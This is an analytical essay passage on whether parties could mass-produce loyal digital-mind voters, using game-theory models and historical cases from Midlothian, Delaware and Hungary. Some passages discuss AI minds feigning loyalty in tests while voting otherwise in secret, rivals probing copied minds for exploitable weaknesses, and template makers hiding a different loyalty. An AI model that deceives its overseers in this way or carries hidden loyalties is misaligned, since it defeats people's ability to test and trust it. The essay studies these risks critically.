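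The party's task is easier than aligning an AI in general, however. A company that wants a trustworthy assistant has to worry about everything the assistant might do, while a party only needs its digital voter to vote for it every few years. Flaws such as laziness or poor arithmetic wouldn't hurt the party. Unless the template has goals of its own that lead it to oppose the party, near-certain support at the ballot seems achievable well before general alignment.

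The party also doesn't need perfect loyalty, since moderate unreliability would make the scheme more expensive but not necessarily ruin it. If each copy votes for the party with probability p and otherwise votes for its only rival, the party gains an average of 2p − 1 net votes per copy. At $100 per copy, a net vote costs about $102 if p is 99%, $167 if p is 80% and $500 if p is 60%.

### Why copies vote alike, and what could separate them

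Copies of one template start with the same motives and ways of reasoning, so the same information should usually lead them to the same vote. But two identical language models can answer the same question differently, because the software picks each token at random according to probabilities the model assigns. This makes little difference if the template strongly favours one party, but copies of a nearly undecided template could split almost evenly.

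The copies would have different experiences during the qualifying period, and some might meet people or read things that changed their minds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of the loyal copies switch to the rival each year and none return. After three years, about 94% are still loyal and a net vote costs $113. After eighteen years, only about 70% are loyal and a net vote costs roughly $1,500. The longer running time is the bigger cause of that increase, but a net vote after eighteen years would cost only $595 if every copy stayed loyal.

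The party could try to prevent desertion by giving its copies no new experiences, or by giving them all the same ones. But the ability to learn and change is one of the traits by which Shiller recognises a digital mind. He thinks it helps people see an individual with a history instead of one of a series of clones. If the law required this trait, or officials simply expected it, keeping the copies identical would weaken their claim to be separate voters. The trade-off between loyalty and individuality may not be severe, because many humans change jobs, friends and religions over eighteen years without changing the party they vote for, and a designer could try to make party loyalty the most stable part of a digital mind's character.

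Information that reaches every copy is more dangerous to the party than gradual drift. A corruption scandal might persuade a few percent of human supporters to switch. If it persuaded one copy, it might persuade nearly all of them, because they would evaluate it in the same way. The party could therefore lose almost the whole bloc at once, even after years of near-perfect loyalty.

A rival might try to cause this deliberately. Bostrom and Shulman point out that somebody with exact copies of a digital mind could experiment on them to find a psychological weakness, then exploit it across the entire group. A rival who obtained one of the party's forty million voters could try thousands of arguments on it, restarting it from the same state each time. Campaigners can't do this to a human voter, who remembers the previous arguments and eventually stops listening.

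The party could reduce the risk by using several templates. With ten templates at $40 million each and four million copies of each, the cost per voter would rise from $100 to only $109. An argument that persuaded the copies of one template might then fail on copies of the other nine, provided the templates were really different. Ten slightly modified versions of one commercial model might share the same weakness.

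Bostrom and Shulman expect that people could reprogram the goals of digital minds directly, so somebody who broke into the party's servers might change its voters' loyalties without having to persuade them. The company hosting the copies would already have access. The company that built the template could also have hidden a different loyalty in it, and a party without strong technical expertise might not discover this before the votes were counted.

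A party with access to its voters could also retrain them shortly before each election to correct any drift, perhaps by comparing every copy with a saved version of the template. Whether the law allowed this would depend partly on what it counted as one mind. If a voter remained the same character after retraining, it could stay registered, and the party could renew its loyalty as often as it liked. If retraining produced a new mind, the qualifying period would start again. But a law that treated every software change as a new mind would also disenfranchise the widow's companion whenever its manufacturer issued an update.

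### Testing loyalty before an election

A party would presumably test its template before spending $4 billion on copies. The obvious test is a mock election, which is easy and cheap to run on a language model. The party could give the template a ballot thousands of times, changing the order of the candidates, the wording of the question and the news it had just read, and count how often it chose the party's candidate. It could also compare results from before and after fine-tuning to measure how much the training had achieved.

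The result would be harder to interpret. Beckmann and Butlin note that some prompts radically change how a language model behaves. A template that chose the party 99% of the time in ordinary tests might choose differently after an unusual conversation, and a rival would be looking for such a conversation. If the party repeated one prompt ten thousand times, it would learn a lot about how the template responds to that prompt, but very little about how its copies would respond in the conversations they had over the next three years.

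A language model in a mock election also has nothing at stake, because it won't live under the government it chooses. Its answer may reflect the character that the prompt brought out instead of a lasting preference. A digital mind that deserved the vote would have interests that the winner could help or harm, and those interests might conflict with the party's. Even a 100% result for a language model would not show that a mind with years of memories would still support a party that intended to delete it after polling day.

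A mind with interests might also behave differently in a test and in a real election. If it knew that the party would delete or retrain disloyal copies, it would have a reason to appear loyal until it could vote in secret. Secret ballots weaken vote buying among humans because the buyer can't check how people voted. They would be less of an obstacle to a party with digital voters, which could give an identical copy the same information and watch how it voted, but only if the copy couldn't tell that the party was watching. The party would also know that something had gone wrong if it had registered forty million voters and received only thirty million votes. But it might not know which copies were responsible, and by then the rival might be in office.

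## Why each party would have to keep up with the other

A party that would rather nobody made digital voters could still have a reason to make them, because its rival might. A small illustrative model, with fictional numbers, helps show how strong this reason is and when it disappears.

### A model with two parties

Parties A and B contest one election, and winning is worth V dollars to each of them. They don't know how humans will vote. A's lead among humans is equally likely to fall anywhere from −M to +M votes, so each party would have an even chance if there were no digital voters. A loyal voter costs c dollars. If A makes a loyal voters and B makes b, A wins with probability

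**1/2 + (a − b)/(2M)**

as long as the gap between a and b is at most M. If the gap is larger, the party with more digital voters is certain to win.

One more loyal voter adds 1/(2M) to a party's chance of winning, so it is worth V/(2M) dollars, and the party profits from making voters when c is below that. If winning is worth $10 billion and M is 10 million, an extra voter is worth $500. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, analyses a model of war with the same structure. Che and Gale (2000) had studied that structure earlier in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*. In Ewerhart's model, peace is stable only if extra troops cost each side at least as much as the added chance of victory is worth, which is equivalent to c being at least V/(2M).

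The threshold depends as much on M as on V. If M were 50 million, an extra voter would be worth $100, but if M were one million, it would be worth $5,000. Countries with reliably close elections would therefore be the most tempting places to make voters. The shape of the uncertainty matters less. If the human margin followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation as in the $500 example, the first extra voter would be worth about $690.

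Now suppose a loyal voter costs $100, the earlier figure for a copy that waits three years to register, and each party can make either none or 40 million. The table gives the expected payoffs in billions of dollars, with Party A's first.

| | B makes none | B makes 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| A makes none | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A makes 40 million | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither party builds digital voters, each has an even chance of winning $10 billion. A party that builds them alone is certain to win and has $6 billion left after paying for them. If both build them, each still has an even chance of winning but has spent $4 billion.

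A therefore gains $1 billion by building, whether or not B builds, and the same is true of B. Both build and expect $1 billion each, though each could have expected $5 billion if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A doesn't need to distrust B to reach this choice, because building would be best for A even if it were sure that B would hold back.

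A fall in the cost per voter could start the race abruptly. Neither party would make any voters at $510 each, but at $490 a party whose rival had none would make 10 million. Similarly, in Ewerhart's model, cheaper or more effective weapons can turn peace into war, and he found it hard to think of a conflict that advances in military technology had brought to a peaceful end.

### Why the numbers don't settle

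If a party could choose any number and its rival had none, it could guarantee victory with 10 million voters for $1 billion and keep $9 billion, so it would not start with 40 million. But if A made 10 million, B's best reply would be 20 million, and A's best reply to that would be 30 million. Each party would keep making 10 million more than its rival until one of them reached 90 million. To be certain of beating that, the other would need 100 million voters, which would cost the entire $10 billion, so it might as well give up. But the leader would then have 80 million more voters than it needed and would wish it had made only 10 million. No pair of numbers would leave both parties content.

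A cap on the number of digital voters each party makes can stop this. If a budget, a shortage of hardware or a law prevents each party from making more than 40 million, both will make 40 million, and neither can do better. The same holds for any cap up to 50 million. At 50 million, each party spends as much as it expects to win, and a lower cap saves both of them money.

Without a ceiling, each party has to choose at random in equilibrium, where each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's. In one equilibrium, each party picks 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 million with equal probability. Its rival then expects $1 billion from any number between zero and 90 million, so it can't do better than picking the same way. In another, each picks 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 million, and both expect to gain nothing.

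Party treasurers don't choose at random, but they do hide their plans, and a rival that can't predict the number they will choose is in much the same position as one facing a random choice. The parties might also approach such a pattern without understanding the theory. Ewerhart proves, for a version of the model with bell-shaped uncertainty, that if each side makes the best reply to its opponent's past choices, the frequency of their choices approaches the equilibrium over time.

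If human votes became very predictable, the contest would approach an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the prize. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) shows that such an auction has no equilibrium in which bidders choose fixed amounts. On average, two equal bidders together spend the full value of the prize, so each can expect to gain nothing. This model fits the race to create voters better than it fits an ordinary campaign, because 20 million more perfectly loyal voters give a party 20 million more votes, while an advertisement may fail to persuade anybody.

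### When equal blocs cancel

If each party creates 40 million loyal digital voters, humans still decide who wins. Suppose party A beats party B among humans by 52 million votes to 48 million. With the digital votes included, A wins by 92 million to 88 million. Digital voters cast 44% of the ballots, but A still wins by 4 million votes.

An evenly matched race poses a different danger from the one in *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, where Stone treats humans as irrelevant once AIs can multiply without limit. If a second AI matched his candidate's 250,000,000 copies, humans would choose between the two AIs. Parties in such a race would also still have to persuade human voters, but with less money left to do it.

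However, the two blocs cancel out only if they produce the same number of net votes, which depends on loyalty as well as size. If 95% of A's 40 million vote as A intended but 99% of B's 40 million vote as B intended, B gains 3.2 million votes, almost enough to erase A's lead among humans. Without a limit on numbers, the blocs may also differ widely in size. If both parties pick at random from 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 million, they pick the same number only one time in five. The rest of the time, the blocs differ by at least 20 million, and the party with the larger bloc wins however humans vote.

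Equal blocs can also prevent decisions that need more than a simple majority. In Florida, a constitutional amendment needs 60% of the vote. If A's 40 million supported an amendment and B's 40 million opposed it, 68 million of the 100 million humans would have to vote for it to pass. Each party could get something close to a veto over such changes, even if its bloc never decided an ordinary election.

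### What an even race still costs

In the example, the parties waste $8 billion, because their chances end up exactly where they started. Economists have long studied this kind of waste in rent seeking, where people spend resources competing for an existing benefit. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* describes a postulate named after Posner, that contestants' total spending equals the value of the prize in equilibrium. That is an average, and spending in individual races can exceed it. If each party chooses at random to create 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 million digital voters, together they will spend more than the $10 billion prize about a quarter of the time.

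Unequal budgets can damage democracy more than the waste does. If A can pay for 40 million voters and B for only 35 million, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%. B has then paid $3.5 billion for a 25% chance worth $2.5 billion, and would have done better to make no voters. An extra half a billion dollars in campaign funds would rarely matter this much today, because each extra dollar of advertising tends to persuade fewer people, while each extra loyal voter adds a full vote until the result is certain.

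A party that pays more per voter is also at a disadvantage. Suppose the contest is an all-pay auction and B pays $125 per voter while A pays $100, perhaps because a chip supplier favors A. By the formulas of Baye and colleagues, A wins 60% of the time and gains $2 billion on average. B gains nothing on average and makes no voters a fifth of the time.

The race would also create 80 million minds whose own interests played no part in the decision to make them. Bostrom and Shulman think we should prefer to create minds whose preferences, taken together, don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population or of other new minds. In a creation race, each party instead designs its voters to want the other party to lose, so if they care about the result, about half of them will be on the losing side at every election.

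Their loyalty would also leave them with little bargaining power, since neither party would gain votes by looking after them. In principle, 80 million voters could be the largest interest group in the country and still get nothing from either party. The harm could be much greater if the parties deleted them after the election. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind that faces an early death but could have a long life might have an especially strong claim to the resources it needs to keep running. A party that planned to delete its voters would create tens of millions of such claims.

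### Moving first and keeping the lead

How much a party gains by starting first depends on whether its rival can respond before the election. If party B can see party A's voters and has time to make its own, A has to make about 90 million to persuade B to give up, which leaves A only $1 billion of the prize. If B can't respond in time, 10 million are enough and A keeps $9 billion.

A qualifying period makes digital voters more expensive, but it can also help a party that starts making them first and in secret. Suppose new minds must wait three years to register, and A starts making them three years and one month before an election. If B finds out two months later, any minds it makes will be unable to register in time for that election.

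After winning, A could close the electoral roll to new digital minds while letting existing ones stay, and present this as a responsible end to the race. B would have to beat A's bloc before it could reverse this, just as it would to reverse the original grant of the vote. A could therefore stay in power for a long time without cancelling elections or excluding any human voters.

The prospect of such a lock-in gives both parties more reason to create voters from the start. If winning once secured five elections, the win would be worth $50 billion instead of $10 billion, and an extra voter $2,500 instead of $500. A creation fee of $1,000 per voter would prevent a race over a single election but not one over five. Each party would also have a defensive reason to create voters, since a single loss could keep it out of power for a generation.

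*Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) models a club whose members repeatedly vote on whom to admit, knowing that newcomers will vote on later candidates. Members may postpone admitting somebody they like because of how that person would vote, or hurry to admit an undesirable candidate whose vote they need. The model differs greatly from a national election, because one vote is enough for admission and the list of candidates is fixed. But a party deciding when to open or close the electoral roll would face the same kind of calculation, and could also design the new voters.

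Voters left over from the last election would also give a party a head start. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel 2011) uses the term for advantages such as incumbency and prior investment, and finds that they affect behaviour very differently from differences in how much contestants value the prize. The all-pay version of the example shows one such difference. If A already has 20 million voters and new ones cost both parties $100, A expects to gain $2 billion, the same as when B paid $125 per voter, but it wins 52% of the time instead of 60%. Most of A's advantage comes from saving money by making fewer new voters. A head start could therefore be very valuable to a party without showing clearly in its record of victories.

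### More elections, parties and districts

In the model, each digital voter votes only once. If the law let digital voters switch off between elections and keep their registration, a party could use the same voter for decades at little extra cost. A voter that cost $600 would be worth making for two elections but not for one. Durable voters would also make the race harder to reverse. If two parties agreed to halve their blocs, as two countries might agree to halve their missile stocks, they would have to delete 40 million minds or take away their votes.

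With three parties, equal blocs no longer simply cancel out. If humans give C 45 million votes, A 30 million and B 25 million, C comfortably wins an election decided by the most votes. But if A and B each add 40 million loyal digital voters and C adds none, C comes last with 45 million votes, behind A with 70 million and B with 65 million. Under proportional representation, C's share of the seats would fall from 45% to 25%. To compete, a new party would need several billion dollars as well as popular policies, so the race might protect two established parties from newcomers even though they wasted money competing with each other.

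Contest theory suggests that some parties may stay out of the race. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun study contests of a similar form with any number of players. When chance plays a large or moderate part in the result, at most one player makes any effort. When it plays a small part, some players choose their effort at random and others may stay out. Baye and colleagues find that with three or more equal bidders, some bidders never bid in some equilibria, though total spending still equals the prize on average. Small parties may therefore give up while the large ones are still creating digital voters.

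In a legislature elected by district, it would also matter where each party's digital voters were registered. Suppose there are 400 seats, and parties A and B each have 40 million digital voters who can register anywhere. If A spreads its voters evenly, it has 100,000 in each district. If B puts all of its voters into 201 districts, it has about 199,000 in each and leads A there by about 99,000. B then wins a majority unless the human voters in at least one of those districts favour A by more than that. Blocs of equal size nationally can therefore give one party a majority, so each party would want to see where its rival's voters had registered before placing its own.

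Whether the race settles may also depend on how winning districts translates into power. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) models contests over many districts where success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. If whoever wins a majority takes the whole prize, equal sides can't settle on fixed levels of effort once there are enough districts, because each would have to put in effort worth more than the half of the prize it expects to win, and would do better by making no effort. If the prize is proportional to the number of districts won, fixed levels can be stable for any number of districts, provided results aren't too sensitive to effort. A loyal voter affects the difference in votes rather than the ratio, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that a race to create voters might settle more easily where losing parties keep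 some power.

### Other makers

Parties might not be the only buyers. A company that expected a $30 billion contract from an A government would value an extra voter for A at $1,500, three times as much as the party does in the example. It could start a race that both parties wanted to avoid. A large group of donors with smaller stakes would find it harder to start one. If fifty donors each expected to gain $200 million from an A victory, an extra voter would be worth $500 to them together but only $10 to each, so none would pay $100 for one alone.

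A foreign state might be willing to pay more for digital voters than anyone in the country, and its rivals might pay for voters on the other side. The state would still need a way to get its voters onto the electoral roll, perhaps through a local company. If voters were cheap compared with armies, even a modest chance of success could make the attempt attractive.

The minds might also copy themselves. The cost per voter would then matter much less, because a working copy could pay for its own hardware. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people may keep producing digital minds until their wages barely cover their costs. A mind earning that little would still have a vote, and the party it supported would gain that vote at no cost.

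In this case, nobody would be trying to match a rival's numbers, so there is no reason to expect blocs of equal size. Suppose two copy groups start with 100,000 members each, and one doubles every year while the other doubles every eighteen months. After twelve years, the first has about 410 million members and the second about 26 million. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution of this kind would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favour of whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run. The winning politics might be those of the minds most willing to spend their earnings on copies.

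### What could prevent a race

The parties could agree not to build digital voters. In the table, this would leave each party $4 billion better off than if both built them. But each would also gain by breaking the agreement. A party that secretly made 10 million voters would expect $9 billion from the next election instead of $5 billion.

Repeated elections could make such an agreement worth keeping. Suppose one violation led both parties to make 40 million voters at every later election. The party that cheated would gain $4 billion once and then lose $4 billion at each later election. It would do better to keep the agreement if it valued each election at more than half as much as the one before. This assumes that it couldn't use its victory to bar its rival's voters from the electoral roll, which would prevent retaliation. An agreement would therefore be least reliable where a single victory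 gave the winner the most power over electoral law.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that AIs could enforce agreements of this kind. Two parties that distrusted each other might together build a "treaty bot" transparent enough for both to understand, but this fails if one can hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less technically skilled party could design the bot and the other could inspect it, but the resulting bot might not be good enough. Bostrom and Shulman also doubt that AI will help as much with reaching agreements as with enforcing them. Even a perfectly enforced agreement between A and B would not bind a foreign state, a wealthy donor or a third party.

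Backlash from human voters might deter a party from being the first to build digital voters, but only if it were severe. A would need two digital voters, at a total cost of $200, to make up for each supporter who switched to B. Building alone would remain worthwhile until offsetting these defections cost A $4 billion, which would take 20 million defectors, or about two-fifths of its human supporters. If the parties expected voters to react that strongly, each would hold back as long as it thought its rival would. But if both parties built, angry humans would have no major party to defect to, so backlash could prevent a race much more easily than it could end one.

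Agreements and backlash both depend on somebody noticing the race in time. An electoral roll might show a sudden rise in digital voters, but only after the qualifying period was over, and it wouldn't show who had paid for them or how loyal they were. Inspectors would have to look inside data centres while the minds were still waiting to qualify. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could have full access to private hardware, report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public, so that both parties could check how it worked. Bostrom and Shulman add that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Inspectors might also be unable to tell a company running a million companions from a party preparing a million voters without asking the minds how they intended to vote.

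## Past cases of parties creating voters

In the two-party model, a party adds voters whenever an extra vote is worth more to it than it costs. People have found lawful ways to add votes to human elections. Cases from Scotland, Delaware and Hungary show what the votes cost, how loyal the voters were and how opponents reacted.

Ordinary immigration and naturalisation don't count as making voters, even if most new citizens favour one party. It is more reasonable to suspect a party of making voters when somebody creates a qualification mainly for the vote that comes with it, or when a governing party decides who qualifies and makes voting easiest for its own supporters.

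### Splitting property in Midlothian

For much of British history, a man needed property in a county to vote there. He didn't have to live there, and he could vote in every constituency where he had property. A landowner could therefore divide his land into parcels just large enough to qualify and transfer them to men he trusted. People called the resulting votes "faggot votes", from an old word for a bundle of sticks that had also come to mean men added to a military roll to make up the numbers. In the eighteenth century, some landowners transferred the land just before an election and took it back straight afterwards.

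In 1879 the former prime minister William Gladstone, a Liberal, agreed to stand in Midlothian, the county around Edinburgh. His Conservative opponent was Lord Dalkeith, heir to the Duke of Buccleuch. The Scotsman, an Edinburgh newspaper, accused the Conservatives of creating 260 votes to keep Gladstone out. The Spectator repeated the number with an "if", and both papers leaned Liberal, so the total is an unproven accusation. But somebody had published the voters' names, and The Spectator described several of the transfers in detail. Charles Dalrymple, a Conservative MP, gave his two brothers a lifetime interest in a field beside his house. A clergyman from South Devon acquired a shop with a back apartment. Fifteen people jointly bought houses in Dalkeith that brought in £75 a year, enough to give each of them a vote.

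Each of those fifteen votes required property worth £5 a year in rent, but the buyers received the rent, so the votes cost much less than it seems. If houses sold for twenty times their annual rent, each buyer tied up £100 and could get most of it back by selling. Dalrymple's family likewise kept the field.

Britain had introduced the secret ballot in 1872, so the organisers couldn't check how anyone voted. They seem to have relied on choosing relatives and political allies. The Spectator wrote that the Liberals were threatening or carrying out reprisals, and the Liberal Democrat History Group says both sides created votes. The Spectator feared the election would become a contest between a few wealthy people.

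Gladstone won by 1,579 votes to 1,368, according to UK Parliament records. If the 260 votes were real and all went to Dalkeith, they made up almost a fifth of his total and cut Gladstone's lead from 471 to 211. That many votes could have decided a slightly closer election.

England's Parliament had outlawed splitting property to create votes in 1695, but the practice continued. Parliament restricted it again for towns in 1867 and for counties in 1884, but let men already on the roll keep their votes for life. The 1884 Act also gave the vote to many more men, which made the remaining artificial votes much less important. In Midlothian in 1885, Gladstone beat Dalrymple, the owner of the field, by 7,879 votes to 3,248, according to UK Parliament's *1885 General Election* page. The alleged 260 votes would have been about 9% of all votes cast there in 1880, but only 2% in 1885.

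### Companies that vote in Delaware

In June 2018, Newark, Delaware, asked voters to approve borrowing about $28 million. Under the city charter, every limited liability company (LLC) that owned property in Newark had a vote. Delaware Public Media's *Legislation introduced to limit LLC votes in Newark elections* reports that an agent for 31 LLCs, which owned 31 parcels of land, legally voted 31 times.

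One person cast all 31 votes, so none could go against that person's wishes. But there is no good evidence that anyone set up the companies in order to vote, and no party was involved. Landlords often put each building in a separate company to limit their liability, so the extra votes may have come at no added cost. To create another vote on purpose, someone would have had to pay for another company and find another parcel for it to own.

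The agent's 31 votes didn't affect the result. The City of Newark (2018) certified that all four questions passed, the closest by 769 votes (1,471 to 702). Non-resident property owners, whose ballots the city counted separately, opposed the fourth question by 67 to 50, but it still passed by 1,568 to 590.

Opponents do not seem to have responded with companies of their own. The city council instead asked the state to change the charter, and the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 109* (2019) became law thirteen months after the referendum. It stopped companies and other artificial entities from voting on city borrowing, and limited anyone who qualified both as a voter and as a property owner to one vote. Non-resident individuals who owned property kept their votes, according to *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter* (2019), an article on the website of John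 Kowalko, the state representative who sponsored the bill.

Since 2008, the charter of Fenwick Island, a Delaware beach town with about 400 full-time residents, has given a vote to any Delaware company, partnership or trust that owns property in the town. WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’* reports that 214 of these entities were on the electoral roll, 12% of all registered voters. In 2024 they cast 109 votes, about a quarter of the total.

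This is weak evidence that anyone created voters. The mayor says most of the entities are family or marital trusts, which people set up to pass on their homes. In 2024 the lowest-placed winner finished 55 votes ahead of the loser. The entities could have decided that seat if they favoured the winner by more than 55 votes, but nobody has shown that they did.

The charter leaves room for abuse. Spotlight Delaware reports that several LLCs can own one house and all register to vote, however small their shares, but that nobody may vote more than once, whether as a resident or for an entity. An adult US citizen has to cast each entity's ballot, so somebody who wanted fifty extra votes would need fifty willing people as well as fifty companies. Companies are not scarce, since Delaware has about 2.1 million registered corporations, more than twice its human population.

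The American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware argued that these votes breached the state constitution's promise of "free and equal" elections. Judge Craig Karsnitz dismissed the case on 26 May 2026. In *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island*, Karsnitz (2026) reasoned that each person and each entity had one vote of equal weight, and that policy was a matter for the legislature. He acknowledged that it was frightening to imagine HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, controlling a small town. This is one trial court's ruling, and the ACLU was considering an appeal. But the decision shows that a guarantee of equal votes may not stop a legislature from admitting a new kind of voter.

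### Hungary's postal voters

Hungary's votes for citizens abroad are a much larger case and harder to classify. After Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won power in 2010, it made it easier for people of Hungarian descent in other countries to become citizens. It also gave citizens without a Hungarian address the right to vote by post, which they first used in 2014. Many of these voters live in Romania and Serbia, and they are real people with a real connection to Hungary. *Határon túl nincs B terv, úgy gyűjtik a szavazatokat a Fidesznek*, an article in the left-leaning newspaper Népszava, accepts that developed democracies around the world let dual citizens vote and use postal ballots.

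The better evidence of partisan design is that Hungary sets different voting rules for two groups of citizens abroad. Hispán (2026), in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, explains that citizens without a Hungarian address can vote by post, while those abroad who keep one must vote at an embassy or consulate. The postal voters overwhelmingly supported Fidesz. An exit poll reported by Daily News Hungary found that voters abroad with a Hungarian address favoured Tisza, Fidesz's main rival.

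These rules fit a partisan motive but don't prove one. Postal voters also have a weaker vote, since they can vote only for a national party list. Lists fill 93 of the 199 seats in parliament, and individual districts elect the other 106 members.

| Election | Registered postal voters | Fidesz's share of postal votes | Estimated effect on seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 378,000 | 96% | 1 |
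| 2022 | About 456,000 | 93% | 2 |
| 2026 | About 496,000 | 84% | 2 or 3 at most |

The estimates for 2018 and 2022 come from a Politico analysis cited in Vâlcu's *Alegeri parlamentare în Ungaria, 12 aprilie*. One seat mattered in 2018 because Fidesz finished with 133, exactly the number it needed for a two-thirds majority. Hispán says Fidesz used its two-thirds majorities to amend the constitution and redraw the electoral system. A few added votes can therefore be very valuable if they take a party across a threshold.

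Postal votes didn't save Hungary's Fidesz government in 2026. XpatLoop's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority in Hungary* (2026) gives Tisza 3,385,890 list votes and Fidesz 2,458,337. About 283,000 of the Fidesz votes, more than one in nine, came by post. Fidesz would have needed over 900,000 more list votes to match Tisza. Tisza won 141 seats, and Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026) reports that the party's majority grew after officials counted the postal ballots and other late votes.

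The postal voters also became less loyal to Fidesz as their number grew. Postal votes rose by about half between 2018 and 2026, from roughly 225,000 to 336,000. But Fidesz's lead over all other parties combined among those voters rose by only about a tenth, from 208,000 to 230,000.

The cost of each vote is hard to estimate. According to Népszava, a foundation in the Romanian city of Cluj received 950 million forints of Hungarian public money in 2025 for handling citizenship applications, voter registration and identity cards. HotNews.ro's *Majoritatea maghiarilor din afara Ungariei, inclusiv România, au votat pentru Viktor Orbán* (2026) puts the number of registered postal voters in Romania at more than 300,000. Dividing the grant by that number gives about 3,000 forints, or roughly ten dollars, per registered voter. The actual cost per vote could be higher or lower, because some of the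 grant paid for other paperwork and the figure leaves out earlier grants and the government's other spending on Hungarian communities abroad.

The opposition did not create voters of its own, and could hardly have done so while Fidesz controlled parliament. Vâlcu reports that opposition parties had previously called for an end to voting by non-resident Hungarians. In 2026 Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, tried persuasion instead, criticising a Slovak law that had angered the Hungarian minority in Slovakia. Tisza won almost 14% of the postal vote, though this doesn't show how much his appeal helped.

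Separately from the grant of the vote, the postal system has weak protections against fraud. ODIHR, the OSCE's election-monitoring office, reported serious concerns about the reliability of the postal register in its *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026). Registrations last ten years, and third parties can collect ballots without formal authorisation. Political Capital (2026) and five other Hungarian civil society groups found that groups close to Fidesz collected ballots in Romania and Serbia, and that thousands of ballot papers went to dead people. They say nobody could verify whether anyone had used those ballots. Interia's *W wyborach na Węgrzech zagłosują zmarli?* (2026) reports that officials had removed only 9,200 dead people from the register since 2013.

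In November 2026, a leaked recording raised the suspicion that activists in Serbia had helped to submit ballots filled in on behalf of other people (Portfolio, *Választási csalás gyanúja merült fel*, 2026). Hungary's foreign ministry, now part of a government led by Fidesz's rival, opened an investigation, but nobody has proved the accusation of fraud.

Postal voters still have the vote. *Teljesen átírná a választások szabályait egy új javaslat* (Gábor, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the election office proposed stricter conditions for postal voting. Tisza's majority is large enough to change the constitution, so a party that most postal voters opposed can now decide what happens to their votes.

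### How strong the incentive seems to be

Midlothian is the clearest evidence for a creation race. Votes were cheap, both parties could create them, and both apparently did. But the Conservatives could have afforded many more. Another 212 loyal votes would have beaten Gladstone. At £5 each, they required property worth £1,060 a year in rent, and the Duke of Buccleuch, who was on the Conservative side, was one of the largest landowners in Britain. The Conservatives may have misjudged how many votes they needed, run out of trustworthy men or worried about public disgust. The model includes only money and the chance of winning, so it would have predicted more votes.

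An arms race also requires both sides to be able to add voters. In Hungary only the governing party could change the law, so the opposition could not add voters of its own. If a country let anyone create digital voters, the situation would be closer to the one in Midlothian, where any party with enough money and property could add them.

The practice ended fastest in Newark, where state legislators who had little to gain from the votes could overrule the city charter. In Midlothian, reform came four years after an election brought the Liberals to power. Hungary's postal voting rules stayed in place while Fidesz, the party that introduced them, was in power, and the new government has yet to replace them. This fits the worry that a party that adds a bloc of voters will protect that bloc while in office. But Fidesz still lost badly once most voters inside Hungary had turned against it, despite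 its postal voters, a favourable electoral system and heavily biased media.

These cases can't show how often parties tempted to create voters would do so. There are few of them, and they are known because a journalist or opponent noticed them. Schemes that drew less attention may have worked better, and many parties may have had similar opportunities and not taken them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

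Each of these methods depended on something scarce. Midlothian's organisers needed qualifying property and a man to hold it. In Newark, each extra vote required somebody to own another parcel of land, and in Fenwick Island every ballot still needs a human to cast it. Hungary could draw only on people with Hungarian ancestry. Népszava puts their number at about 1.7 million in neighbouring countries, with hundreds of thousands more elsewhere. The number of registered postal voters rose by about 78,000 between 2018 and 2022, but by only about 40,000 over the next four years.

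One of the remedies that worked in Midlothian would be less effective against digital voters copied from a template. Adding thousands of human voters made a few hundred artificial votes unimportant because the landowners couldn't easily make thousands more. A party with a template could respond by making more copies.

The human voters could also change their minds. Fidesz's share of the postal vote fell by twelve percentage points in eight years, despite public money and the support of the main Hungarian party in Romania. A party might design digital voters to be much less likely to shift in this way. The Newark companies' votes were closer to being that reliable, but only because the companies had no minds and one person voted for them all.

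The companies were also easy to remove from the electorate because this wronged nobody. Even a government that most of them opposed would find it much harder to justify taking the vote from half a million Hungarian citizens who have broken no rule. A digital voter could be as reliable as one of the Newark companies and have as strong a claim to its vote as a Hungarian citizen in Romania.

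## Whether cheap creation or the vote is the source of the danger

If a digital voter has as strong a claim to its vote as any other citizen, it seems unfair to blame the vote for what a party does with it. The obvious alternative is to blame cheap creation. On this view, countries with equal votes have not had to worry about parties breeding supporters because people are slow and expensive to raise and nobody can fix their opinions in advance. Digital minds would change those facts, but not the principle that members of an electorate deserve equal votes.

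Bostrom and Shulman come close to this view when they list mass-produced voters among the problems of cheap AI reproduction, though they would accept changing the voting rules as a solution.

### Why parties don't breed voters

If raising a child to voting age costs $200,000, no party would pay to gain a vote this way, because an extra vote was worth $500 to a party in the two-party model. But parents already pay that cost for their own reasons, so a party that persuaded its supporters to have larger families would gain voters for little more than the price of the campaign. It would have to wait eighteen years for them, and some would vote for the other side. So the delay and the children's unpredictable opinions seem to protect elections more than the cost does.

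Laws also protect elections, a point missing from the argument. Immigration can add adults to a country much faster than births can, but most countries make newcomers wait for citizenship before they can vote in national elections. Equal voting also has a shorter history than it seems, since some British graduates and business owners had a second vote until Parliament abolished it in 1948.

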